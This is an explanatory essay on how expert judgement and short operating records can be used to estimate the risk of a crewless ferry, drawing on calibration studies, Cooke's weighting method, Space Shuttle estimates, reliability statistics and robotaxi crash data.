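Wright and colleagues examined nine studies that compared experts with the public, and found little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately, or even differently. In an influential early study, Slovic and colleagues asked a panel of "experts" that included a geographer, a lawyer and an economist to rate hazards across the whole of society. Experts and lay people in these studies also tended to differ in age, sex and education, which affect how people see risk.

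Insurance underwriters deal with death rates at work, but when researchers asked them about death rates in the population, they did only slightly better than lay people. Rae and Alexander report that this advantage disappears when experts forecast something nobody yet knows. In such studies, the experts gave narrower ranges than lay people but were no more accurate.

A naval architect could still know more about a ferry than a passenger does, despite these results. Most of the studies asked about broad hazards, and many had no correct answer to compare the estimates with. Rae and Alexander themselves think it plausible that expert judgement deserves special weight "for well understood local causal mechanisms". For example, an engineer who knows a ferry's thrust and hull shape can predict fairly well whether it will hold its position in a given current, but has no comparable model for how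 often a bored operator will misread a screen.

Tetlock and colleagues also found that the value of expertise depends on the question. They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and the forecasters had little time to think, so the study is stronger evidence that long-range expertise can exist than of how common it is.

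### When experience turns into skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuition works. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they tried to explain why each had found what he expected. They concluded that an intuitive judgement deserves trust when two conditions hold. The surroundings must be regular enough to be predictable, and the person must have had a chance to learn those regularities.

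Klein's fire commanders satisfied both conditions. They had seen many burning buildings, fires follow physical laws, and a commander soon finds out whether a plan has worked. They could usually think of one good course of action without comparing alternatives. Nurses in a neonatal unit recognised dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how.

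As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless. He remained confident even after learning this, and called the feeling the illusion of validity. Kahneman and Klein both conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. This is a problem for a workshop, because the most confident mariner may well be the most persuasive.

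The person making the judgement also has to take in the feedback, and the feedback has to show whether the judgement was right. Wright and colleagues describe blackjack dealers who saw thousands of hands a week but estimated the frequency of certain hands no better than other people, possibly because they had no reason to pay attention. They also borrow the example of a waiter who gives poor service to customers he expects to tip badly. The customers leave small tips, and he believes he judged them correctly.

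Safety work distorts feedback in a similar way. If an expert rates a hazard as likely, the designers will probably try to remove it. When no accident follows, nobody can tell whether the expert exaggerated the hazard or the designers removed it. An expert who rates a hazard as unlikely may see years without an accident as confirmation, but years would usually pass without a rare accident even if the estimate were ten times too low.

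Some questions about a crewless ferry meet both conditions, and others meet neither. A mariner has made thousands of manoeuvres with immediate results and learned from them how small vessels drift in wind. Nobody has comparable experience of a shore operator's lapses, and the pattern of lapses may change when developers alter the alarms. An assessor should therefore decide whom to trust separately for each question, and should not accept a mariner's figure for missed alarms just because the mariner answered well about wind.

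### How the question changes the answer

Even experts who know the subject may express their knowledge badly. A common error is anchoring, where people start from the first figure they think of or hear and adjust it too little. If an analyst asks for a best estimate and then for a range, the range tends to stay close to that estimate. Rae and Alexander therefore pass on the advice to ask for the upper and lower limits first.

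The information given with the question also affects experts' estimates. A briefing that describes the operator's job at length and the motors in one paragraph will probably lead experts to attribute more of the risk to the operator. The missing detail about the motors should make them less certain, but it rarely does. One remedy is to let experts ask for the information they want instead of giving them a finished summary.

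Asking experts for words instead of numbers is no safer, because two experts who both call an event "medium likelihood" may have very different frequencies in mind. The numerical format also affects how well calibrated the answers are. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues on short-term forecasts, 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they answered in probabilities than when they answered in odds.

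Fault trees break a problem into smaller ones, which can be easier to estimate. Most people, for example, can work out the chance of drawing one ace from a pack but not the chance of drawing two in a row. Breaking up a problem makes the combined estimates more coherent, but in the few tests that Wright and colleagues could find, forecasts built from parts were no better calibrated than forecasts of the whole. If the experts share a bias about each part, multiplying their estimates together makes the error larger.

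For example, suppose an accident needs three things to go wrong, each with a true probability of 10%. If the experts put each at 5%, their estimate for the accident is one in 8,000, while the true figure is one in 1,000. An error of a factor of two in each judgement becomes an error of a factor of eight in the result. A fault tree still lets other people see which judgement to question.

### Averaging and its limits

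Combining several experts' estimates nearly always beats picking one expert at random. Suppose a jar holds 250 marbles and two people guess 240 and 270. Their errors are 10 and 20, so a randomly chosen guess is wrong by 15 on average. The mean guess is 255, which is wrong by only 5. The errors partly cancel because one guess is too low and the other too high.

Averaging experts' estimates does not remove a bias they all share, however many experts an assessor asks. Suppose the true value is 250 and two people guess 230 and 240. The mean is 235, and its error of 15 equals the average error of the two guesses, so averaging has neither helped nor hurt.

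Discussion may help experts correct misunderstandings and share facts, but they may also settle on the view of the most senior or confident person. Rae and Alexander recommend that group members share their information as well as their estimates, that someone make sure minority views are heard, and that everyone be able to revise their own estimate afterwards.

They are much more critical of elaborate mathematics for combining opinions. A review they cite found more than thirty papers on maritime accidents that fed expert opinions into Bayesian networks. Most claimed that this made the results more objective or less biased, but none gave evidence that it made the estimates more accurate. They make the same complaint about neural networks and fuzzy logic, which represents vague terms such as "fairly likely" mathematically. Such methods may still be useful for organising a problem, but their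 complexity makes it harder for readers to find the guesses behind the results.

### Weighting experts by a test

Roger Cooke has spent decades developing the Classical Model, another way to combine experts' judgments, which gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Each expert first answers questions from their own field to which the analyst knows the answers, or soon will. For each question, they give the values they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. They then answer the questions the analyst actually wants answered in the same form.

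The outer values enclose a 90% interval, so on 20 test questions a well-calibrated expert should expect about two true answers to fall outside it, one below and one above. The other 18 should divide evenly around the middle values. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart from this pattern by chance at least as much as the real expert did. The table shows the standard calculation for three invented experts whose misses fall equally on both sides.

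| True answers outside the 90% intervals | Below, lower middle, upper middle, above | Approximate calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| 6 of 20 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| 10 of 20 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 |

The third expert claimed to be 90% sure each time but was right half the time, which bad luck can't credibly explain. The second expert is probably overconfident too, but 20 questions are too few to be certain.

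An expert could avoid misses by giving absurdly wide ranges, so Cooke also calculates an information score, which is higher when the ranges are narrow compared with a common background range. The weight is the product of the two scores:

weight = calibration score × information score, if the calibration score reaches the cut-off

weight = 0, if it does not

The analyst then scales the weights to add up to one. The cut-off can be a fixed value, such as 0.05, or the value at which the combined estimate scores best on the test questions.

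Suppose the three experts have information scores of 0.8, 2 and 3. The first expert's weight is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and the second's is 0.10 × 2 = 0.2. The third gets no weight, despite having the narrowest ranges, because their calibration score is below a cut-off of 0.05. The first expert therefore contributes 80% of the combined estimate and the second 20%. Calibration affects the weights more than information does because calibration scores can vary by a factor of thousands, whereas information scores usually vary much less.

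### What the tests have found

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected results from 49 studies since 2006, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. The 516 experts gave 6,508 answers to test questions. Only 133 of them, about a quarter, had a calibration score above 0.05, but most panels included at least one expert who did. The best and worst scores in a panel generally differed by a factor of 10,000 or more.

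Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the combined estimate on the remaining 20%, because testing the weights on the questions used to choose them would prove little. With ten questions, they repeated this for all 45 ways of leaving out two. Weighted combinations had a better overall score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The typical ratio of the weighted score to the equal-weight score was 1.63.

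This improvement came from narrower ranges. The average calibration score was slightly worse with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). Narrower ranges are useful for forecasting costs, but a ferry regulator might prefer wider, better-calibrated ranges, since underestimating the risk could do much more harm than a vague answer.

The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 test questions. When analysts recalculated the weights with different questions left out, only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from none of the total to all of it. Cooke and colleagues say their tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

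They also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck by shuffling each panel's answers at random among its members a thousand times. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Some experts therefore seem to be persistently better calibrated than others, and giving every expert equal weight ignores this.

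Cooke developed the method he is defending, but the test is hard to dismiss as a product of his enthusiasm. Researchers still disagree about what its results mean for the questions that matter. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that doing well on the test questions mostly takes skill in handling probabilities, so someone who knows little but describes their ignorance well can be given more weight than a real specialist. Cooke replies that the test is meant to measure calibration, and that he sees no reason why someone well calibrated on the test questions would be poorly calibrated on the others. Rae and Alexander treat the matter as open.

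### Are there test questions for a crewless ferry?

Whether Cooke's reply holds probably depends on how closely the test questions resemble the real ones. His collection includes studies of errors by air traffic controllers and by flight crews, each with five experts and eight to ten test questions. Those industries keep extensive records that an analyst can use to write test questions, but few comparable records exist for shore control centres.

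An analyst assessing a ferry could still find some questions for scoring experts, such as how many times in a month the safety officer on a trial ferry took control, how many seconds operators in a simulator needed to acknowledge a message, or how often a mobile network along a canal failed for more than ten seconds last year. Experts could also answer some questions before a trial and be scored afterwards, since Cooke's method only requires that the true values become known.

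Testing experts on the probabilities of common events under supervision would identify people who are far too sure of themselves. It would be much less useful for identifying who can estimate the chance of a fatal collision, a rare event, once the safety officer has left the ferry. An engineer might be well calibrated on network failures because they have looked at years of network data, but have nothing similar to rely on when estimating the chance of a collision.

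If an analyst can't find suitable test questions, equal weights are easier to defend than weights based on rank or years of service. But a simple average does not replace testing the experts, and the analyst should also report the individual answers.

### Autosub3 and the ice

Another approach is to ask experts only for the information missing from the records. Britain's National Oceanography Centre did this for Autosub3, a robot submarine it planned to send under the floating end of Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica in January 2009. A fault that would be minor in open water could cause the loss of the vehicle under the ice, where it can't surface and nobody can reach it. Its predecessor, Autosub2, had disappeared under another Antarctic ice shelf in 2005.

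The underwater vehicle Autosub3 had an operating history, but mostly from less dangerous places. *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) started from the 63 faults and incidents in that history. Eight specialists in such vehicles estimated how likely each one would have been to cause the loss of the vehicle in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. They did not have to estimate how often faults occur, because the record already provided that.

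Brito and colleagues combined the answers with the distances the vehicle had travelled before each fault. They used a form of the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how many patients survive for a given time. In this version, each fault multiplies the chance of survival by

1 − p / n

where p is the experts' probability that the fault would cause a loss, and n is the number of missions that had lasted at least as far as the point where the fault occurred.

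As an invented example, suppose a record contains 20 similar faults, each at a distance that 40 missions reached. If the experts think such a fault has a 1% chance of causing a loss in open water, the vehicle's chance of surviving that distance is (1 − 0.01/40)^20, or about 99.5%. If they put the chance at 30% under an ice shelf, it falls to (1 − 0.30/40)^20, or about 86%. The fault record is the same in both cases, so the risk of loss rises from about 0.5% to 14% entirely because of what the experts believe about the ice.

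How an analyst combines differing answers can matter almost as much. Suppose seven of eight experts give a fault a 1% chance of causing a loss, and the eighth says 50%. The mean is about 7%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 1.6%. No formula can determine which is right. The eighth expert may have misunderstood the fault, or may be the only one who has lost a vehicle that way, so the analyst should ask that expert to explain the answer before averaging.

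Griffiths writes in *Results of Expert Judgments* that the estimated risk was an important factor in managing the expedition. He also admits that such judgements are highly subjective, and that experts often make them without a statistical analysis of past failures. Autosub3's return from the glacier is weak evidence that the estimate was right, because a vehicle with a 20% chance of being lost would also return four times out of five.

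The same approach could help with a ferry undergoing trials. The developers could record every fault and every intervention by the safety officer, then ask experts what would have happened with nobody on board. Experts could answer this more easily than a question about fatal accidents per year, because they would be judging a specific event. The developers would have to record small faults honestly, and the record would still omit any hazard that had not yet appeared in some form.

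### What early estimates missed on the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is a rare case where early risk estimates can be compared with later knowledge. It flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two Shuttles with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett's *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* compares the estimates analysts made during the programme with a retrospective calculation, which applied the final risk model and everything NASA had learned to the Shuttle as it was on each flight.

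| When analysts made the estimate | Basis | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | The same approach with more failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | Partial risk model | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Unpublished, similar model | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010 | Full risk models | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| In hindsight, for the first flight in 1981 | Final model, design of 1981 | 1 in 12 |

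By this calculation, the 1982 estimate was too low by a factor of about 80 to 800, and the 1983 estimate by a factor of about three. The estimates from the 1990s are not directly comparable with the figure of one in 12, because they describe a Shuttle that NASA had changed after Challenger.

The retrospective figure is also an estimate, and it may be too high. If every flight before Challenger had carried a risk of one in 12, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been about 12%. At one in 35, it would have been about 50%. NASA may have been lucky, or the analysts may have given the known accidents too much weight. Even a risk of one in 35 is far higher than one in 1,000.

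The 1982 judgement failed even though engineers already knew, before the accidents, that cold could damage the rubber seals in the boosters and that foam from the fuel tank could hit the Shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues call these risks underappreciated rather than unknown, and blame inadequate tests of the models and overconfidence after earlier successes. Hazard workshops could have listed both dangers correctly and still left NASA with a risk estimate that was much too low.

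Organisations may also prefer not to have a high risk estimate. Jones writes in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* that risk analysis for the Apollo moon programme predicted many astronaut deaths. People believed the result, but NASA stopped the analysis because it could have damaged the programme. The Shuttle's early estimates therefore came from an organisation that had reasons to welcome optimistic ones.

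### Adding a margin for what the analysis left out

Engineers routinely allow for nasty surprises in a spacecraft's weight or budget. Benjamin and colleagues propose doing the same for risk. The analyst calculates the risk from the known hazards, then multiplies it by a factor for hazards that nobody has found or that everyone has underestimated:

total risk = K × calculated risk

Suppose a ferry must have no more than one fatal accident in 10,000 years, and the regulator chooses K = 4. The calculated risk must then be no higher than one fatal accident in 40,000 years.

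They estimate the factor from several industries. Just before the Challenger accident, the Shuttle's risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown without the lessons of the two accidents. They put the factor at about ten for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which were developed in a hurry during the Cold War, and at about three for the American Atlas. It was about one for the Delta rocket, because its designers started from an older rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

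Nuclear power gives a similar range. The first full risk study of American reactors predicted one core-melt accident per 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, three had occurred worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate. Two of them occurred in the first 4,000 reactor-years, at ten times the predicted rate. These multiples are only a rough guide, because three accidents are a small sample and reactors elsewhere differed from the American ones in the study.

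Benjamin and colleagues associate a high factor with complicated interactions between subsystems, new technology, tight schedules and weak oversight of suppliers. An autonomous ferry has at least the first two. But nobody has measured K for an autonomous ship, so choosing between a factor of one and a factor of ten requires another expert judgement. Experts who regard the shore control centre as a new kind of workplace will choose a larger factor than those who think the ferry is basically an electric boat with extra computers and compare it to Delta.

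A margin is still better than the usual practice of comparing the calculated figure directly with the limit, which assumes that K is one. The Shuttle and the early rockets are good evidence against that assumption for new systems. However, a factor based on past systems is not guaranteed to be large enough for the next one. Even multiplying the 1982 estimate by ten would have given NASA a risk of at most one in 100, whereas the retrospective figure is one in 12.

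### Does a decision need a number?

Despite this record, Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief to be revised as data arrive, argue that a decision-maker can't really avoid assigning probabilities to new systems. Suppose a sprinkler system costs €200,000 and would prevent a fire that would do €20 million of harm. On a simple comparison of costs, the owner should buy it if the chance of such a fire during the ferry's life is above 1%. An owner who decides against the sprinklers because nobody knows the probability makes the same choice as someone who believes it is below 1%.

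Bayesians also argue that degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability. For example, an engineer might give a 60% chance that a ferry will break down this year and a 60% chance that it will not. If the engineer takes these figures seriously, they should be willing to pay €60 for a ticket that pays €100 if the ferry breaks down, and €60 for one that pays €100 if it does not. The two tickets cost €120 and exactly one of them will pay €100, so the engineer loses €20 whether or not the ferry breaks down.

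The argument shows only that beliefs should be coherent, while critics of subjective probabilities mostly object that the beliefs may be poorly informed. Suppose two experts each put the risk of a serious fire on a ferry at 1%. One has studied fires on hundreds of similar ferries, while the other has no relevant data and chose a number that sounded reasonable. As with a risk index, readers can't see this difference from the number alone.

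A Bayesian can answer that the experts should each give a range of possible values. The first might say the chance is almost certainly between 0.8% and 1.3%, while the second might allow anything from 0.01% to 10%. If both ranges average 1% and the owner has to decide today, the difference may not matter. It matters a great deal if the owner can wait for a fire test, because the result could completely change the second expert's estimate while hardly changing the first's.

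Asking for a range is sound in theory, but it relies on experts knowing how little they know. About three quarters of the experts in Cooke's collection failed a test of that ability on questions from their own fields. A range also covers only the causes of fire that the expert has thought of. The Shuttle analysts gave a range of "1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000", and the retrospective figure is far outside it.

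Rae and Alexander would therefore move the emphasis from measuring risk to describing it. They want an assessment to explain what could cause an accident, what prevents it and how good the evidence is. They call expert estimates "not fit for purpose when used as truth-engines". One approach they find promising centres the assessment on a description of the uncertainty, including how strong the underlying knowledge is, instead of on a probability. They concede that there is no agreement yet on how best to communicate this, and that treating expert judgement purely as communication fits poorly with regulations that set numerical risk targets.

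The sprinkler example suggests a partial compromise. The owner doesn't need to know whether the chance of a fire is 2% or 6%, because the sprinklers are worth buying either way. An expert only has to say whether the chance could reasonably be below 1%, and others can challenge the expert's reasons. Many design decisions are probably like this. But if a regulator requires fewer than one fatal accident in 10,000 years, and the experts' answers range from one in 3,000 years to one in a million years, the approval depends on whose figure the assessor uses.

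## What a short operating record can and cannot add

Once a ferry is in service, assessors can compare the experts' estimates with what happens. If it runs for 2,000 hours (about five and a half months at twelve hours a day) without a serious failure, the most pessimistic estimates become hard to defend, but many others still fit the record.

### The rule of three

If serious failures happen independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of getting through n hours without one is

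P(no failure) = e^(−λn)

The higher the rate, the luckier the ferry must have been. An analyst can work out the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 2,000 failure-free hours is 3/2,000, or 1.5 failures per 1,000 hours. A ferry that failed this often would have six or seven serious failures a year, but would still have a 5% chance of completing its first 2,000 hours without one. If one failure had occurred in those hours, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7, and the bound would rise to about 2.4 per 1,000 hours.

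The 95% means that a ferry with a true rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of such a good record. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound. To give a probability for the rate itself, an analyst also needs to know how plausible each rate was before the ferry sailed.

The formula depends on three assumptions:

- The failure rate is constant. In reality, early faults may disappear while parts wear out and operators become less attentive.
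- The system stays the same. If the developers replace the object detector after 1,500 hours, only 500 of the hours belong to the present ferry.
- The conditions are representative. A record from May to October contains no ice and few dark evenings.

Deciding what counts as a failure also requires expert judgement. If a staff member on board took control twelve times, the record can be called failure-free only if experts judge that the ferry would have coped without help each time.

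### How many miles would be enough

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same calculation to driverless cars to find how far they would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to drive about 3 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

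This is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 400 years and 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock point out that safer cars make the problem harder, because there are fewer events to count.

Injuries can be studied with far fewer miles. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough for the same kind of claim. Accepting 50% confidence, as the car industry sometimes does for components, would also reduce the 275 million miles to about 64 million.

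The figures are even less encouraging for ferries. If a regulator allows one fatal accident per 10,000 ferry-years, then by the rule of three, showing that a design meets this limit takes 30,000 ferry-years without a fatal accident, or 300 years for a fleet of 100 identical ferries.

### When belief outweighs the record

An assessor who cannot wait that long can combine the record with what experts already believe. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show how to do this with a gamma distribution, a family of curves that can describe beliefs about an unknown rate. Two numbers, a and b, set the curve's shape and scale, and the expected failure rate is a/b. After x failures in t hours, the expected rate becomes

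(a + x) / (b + t)

Suppose two experts both use a shape of a = 1. The optimist expects one failure per 100,000 hours, so b = 100,000. The pessimist expects one per 1,000 hours, so b = 1,000. The table shows how their estimates change as the ferry runs without failing.

| Failure-free hours | Optimist expects one failure in | Pessimist expects one failure in | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 100 |
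| 2,000 | 102,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 34 |
| 10,000 | 110,000 hours | 11,000 hours | 10 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 hours | 101,000 hours | 2 |

After 2,000 hours without a failure, the optimist's expected failure rate has hardly changed. The pessimist's has fallen to a third of its starting value but is still 34 times the optimist's. A single failure in that time would have doubled both expected rates and left the ratio at 34. The two rates come within a factor of two of each other only after 100,000 hours, which is almost 23 years at twelve hours a day.

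In Littlewood and Strigini's treatment, the optimist starts with exactly the distribution that a person with no initial opinion would reach after seeing 100,000 failure-free hours of operation. She may have good reasons for starting there, but an assessor should ask what evidence she has that is equivalent to those hours.

A short record can also help an assessor decide which expert to believe, though it is much better at exposing an overconfident expert than at confirming a good one. Before the ferry sailed, the optimist's distribution implied a 98% chance of 2,000 hours without failure, while the pessimist's implied 33%. The clean record therefore favours the optimist by about three to one, which is far from decisive. One or more failures would have favoured the pessimist by 34 to one, because the optimist's distribution gave them only a 2% chance.

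### The limit on proving very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini asked whether anyone could demonstrate the failure rates that standards demand of critical software. The usual figure for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. This is still a sensible target, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

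A person with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. To give even odds of a billion more hours, that person would first have to watch a billion hours without a failure. Someone with prior opinions can reach the conclusion sooner, but then it rests mostly on those opinions. In one example, engineers test a program for 1,000 hours and want even odds that it will run for a million. An observer can conclude this after the test only by starting with odds that are nearly as good. With one choice of prior, the probability rises from 46% before the test to 50% after it.

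Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the limit. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so fixing the remaining ones improves the program less and less. In data from a military-style command and control system, the total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't may be to run the program for another long period without failure.

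Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from outside the test, such as a company's past success with the same development method. If all ten earlier products met their targets, and the assessor began with no opinion of the method, the expected chance that the next one will is (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 92%. The remaining 8% chance of missing the target is large when the target is one failure in a billion hours. Mathematical proofs are another source of evidence, but they apply to a description of the software and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Combining these sources gives more confidence than any one of them, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

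Their argument is more than thirty years old, but faster computers do not weaken it because it depends on the amount of evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

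One practical answer is to design the system so that its safety depends less on the software. British nuclear guidelines, for example, have barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needed other protection as well. A ferry could have a simple, separate device that stops the motors when an obstacle is too close. If the main software and this device failed independently, modest reliability in each would be enough. But fog could defeat both, so the assessor would have to find out how often they would fail together.

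### Asking experts for less

The optimist and the pessimist each had to describe a complete probability distribution, although few engineers have beliefs that detailed. The distribution's shape may have been chosen for mathematical convenience, and it can strongly affect the result when the data contain few or no failures.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The analyst asks experts only for statements they can justify, such as "I am 90% confident that this car meets its engineering goal." Many probability distributions fit such a statement, and the analyst uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion, so that no hidden assumption can make the car look safer.

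In their main example, the goal is a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, and the company wants to claim with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe as humans. If nobody has died, the least favourable distribution has only two possibilities. Either the car just meets its goal and is no better, or its death rate is just above the human rate, where it is hardest to tell apart from an acceptable car. For small rates, the odds that the car is acceptable after n miles without a death are very nearly

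odds = θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

where θ is the experts' confidence in the goal, ε is the death rate set as the goal, and p is the highest acceptable rate. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1.

Experts who are 90% confident start with odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying these odds by the required 2.1 takes only 69 million miles. Experts who are 10% confident start at 1 to 9 and need 476 million miles. Experts who start at even odds need about 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure.

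The formula also applies to a ferry. Suppose the highest acceptable rate is one serious failure per 1,000 hours and the goal is one per 100,000. Experts who are 90% confident in the goal need about 750 failure-free hours to support the claim, while experts who are 50% confident need about 3,000. A record of 2,000 failure-free hours would therefore be enough for the first group but not the second.

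The method therefore reduces but does not eliminate the dependence on expert opinion. An assessor can examine a single statement of confidence more easily than a whole curve, but the statement can still be wrong, as the poor calibration of most experts in Cooke's studies suggests. Zhao and colleagues propose starting from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of safety faults. This is good advice for nuclear shutdown systems, but a ferry project has hardly any similar systems to count.

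The conservative method also requires much more testing once deaths occur. To support a claim that cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles with 43 deaths, while the conservative method requires about 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. After deaths, the least favourable distribution divides the experts' belief between an almost perfect car and one that is just too dangerous, and each death is strong evidence against the almost perfect one. A regulator may reasonably find this too strict, but the example shows that strong confidence in a design reduces the testing required only if the design performs as well as expected.

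No single distribution is cautious for every purpose. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable distribution for one question, such as whether the rate is below a limit, can be too optimistic for another, such as what the expected rate is. An analyst therefore has to find the worst case separately for each question.

### A new route or a new version of the software

So far, the ferry and its surroundings have stayed the same, but developers will update the software and a successful operator will want to open new routes. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that they know of no way to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. Under *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), road tests support a reliability claim only if they use the version of the software that the claim covers, so each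 version needs some road testing of its own.

An update usually leaves most of the system unchanged, so discarding the whole record each time would be wasteful. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask experts how confident they are that the car is at least as safe after an update, or in a new city, as it was before. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is exactly enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers.

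| Confidence that the new version or city is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If the experts are 99% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, it still needs more than a quarter of the miles in the original test. If they are 80% confident, it needs more miles than the old version did. This seems absurd, because the assessor could apparently reduce the testing by ignoring the old record. Zhao and colleagues explain that the two assessments start from different beliefs. The experts were 90% confident that the old version met its goal, but they have said only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

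A very long clean record for an old version can even increase the number of miles needed to assess the new one. The record makes it more likely that the old version was exceptionally safe, and in the worst case this also makes it more likely that the old version was excellent and the new one is not. A regulator probably should not demand extra tests because a company's previous product did very well. The old record counts as evidence for the new version only as far as someone can justify the claim that nothing important has become worse.

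After a change to a ferry or its route, the effort needed to justify relying on its earlier operating hours should depend on the change. Moving a message to the centre of the operator's screen is unlikely to affect how the ferry detects a kayak, but retraining the detection software could affect every encounter. A new route could bring stronger currents or a stretch with poor mobile coverage. The old hours would then still be good evidence about the motors and batteries, but weak evidence about the communication link.

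### What the robotaxi record shows

Driverless taxis now provide the best test of these ideas. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its own data. The company estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 841 crashes. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about three instead of 58.

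A company's figures about its own product need independent checks, and some exist. A paper on Waymo's first 56.7 million miles passed peer review and was accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, though the research was the company's own. According to Waymo's summary, the paper reported 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The preprint, submitted to a journal, covers crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts with driverless cars, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read the description of each of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They concluded that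 this was true of only 22%. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers.

So even a record of millions of miles depends partly on expert judgement about what counts as a crash. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each incident, and they discussed those on which no two agreed. Different rules would have changed the result, but probably not enough to remove the 68% difference.

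The results vary more between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the IIHS researchers found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the cars crashed slightly more often than people. Waymo's later figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin. The two sets are not directly comparable, because Waymo counts only crashes with injuries and adjusts the human rate for unreported injury crashes and for the parts of each city where its cars drive. Still, someone judging the service by its first miles in Austin might have reached the wrong conclusion.

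Death rates remain much harder to assess, as Kalra and Paddock predicted. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the period they studied. By the rule of three, 50 million miles without a death support an upper bound of six deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's report. The cars could have had a much lower death rate than human drivers, but the record was too short to show it.

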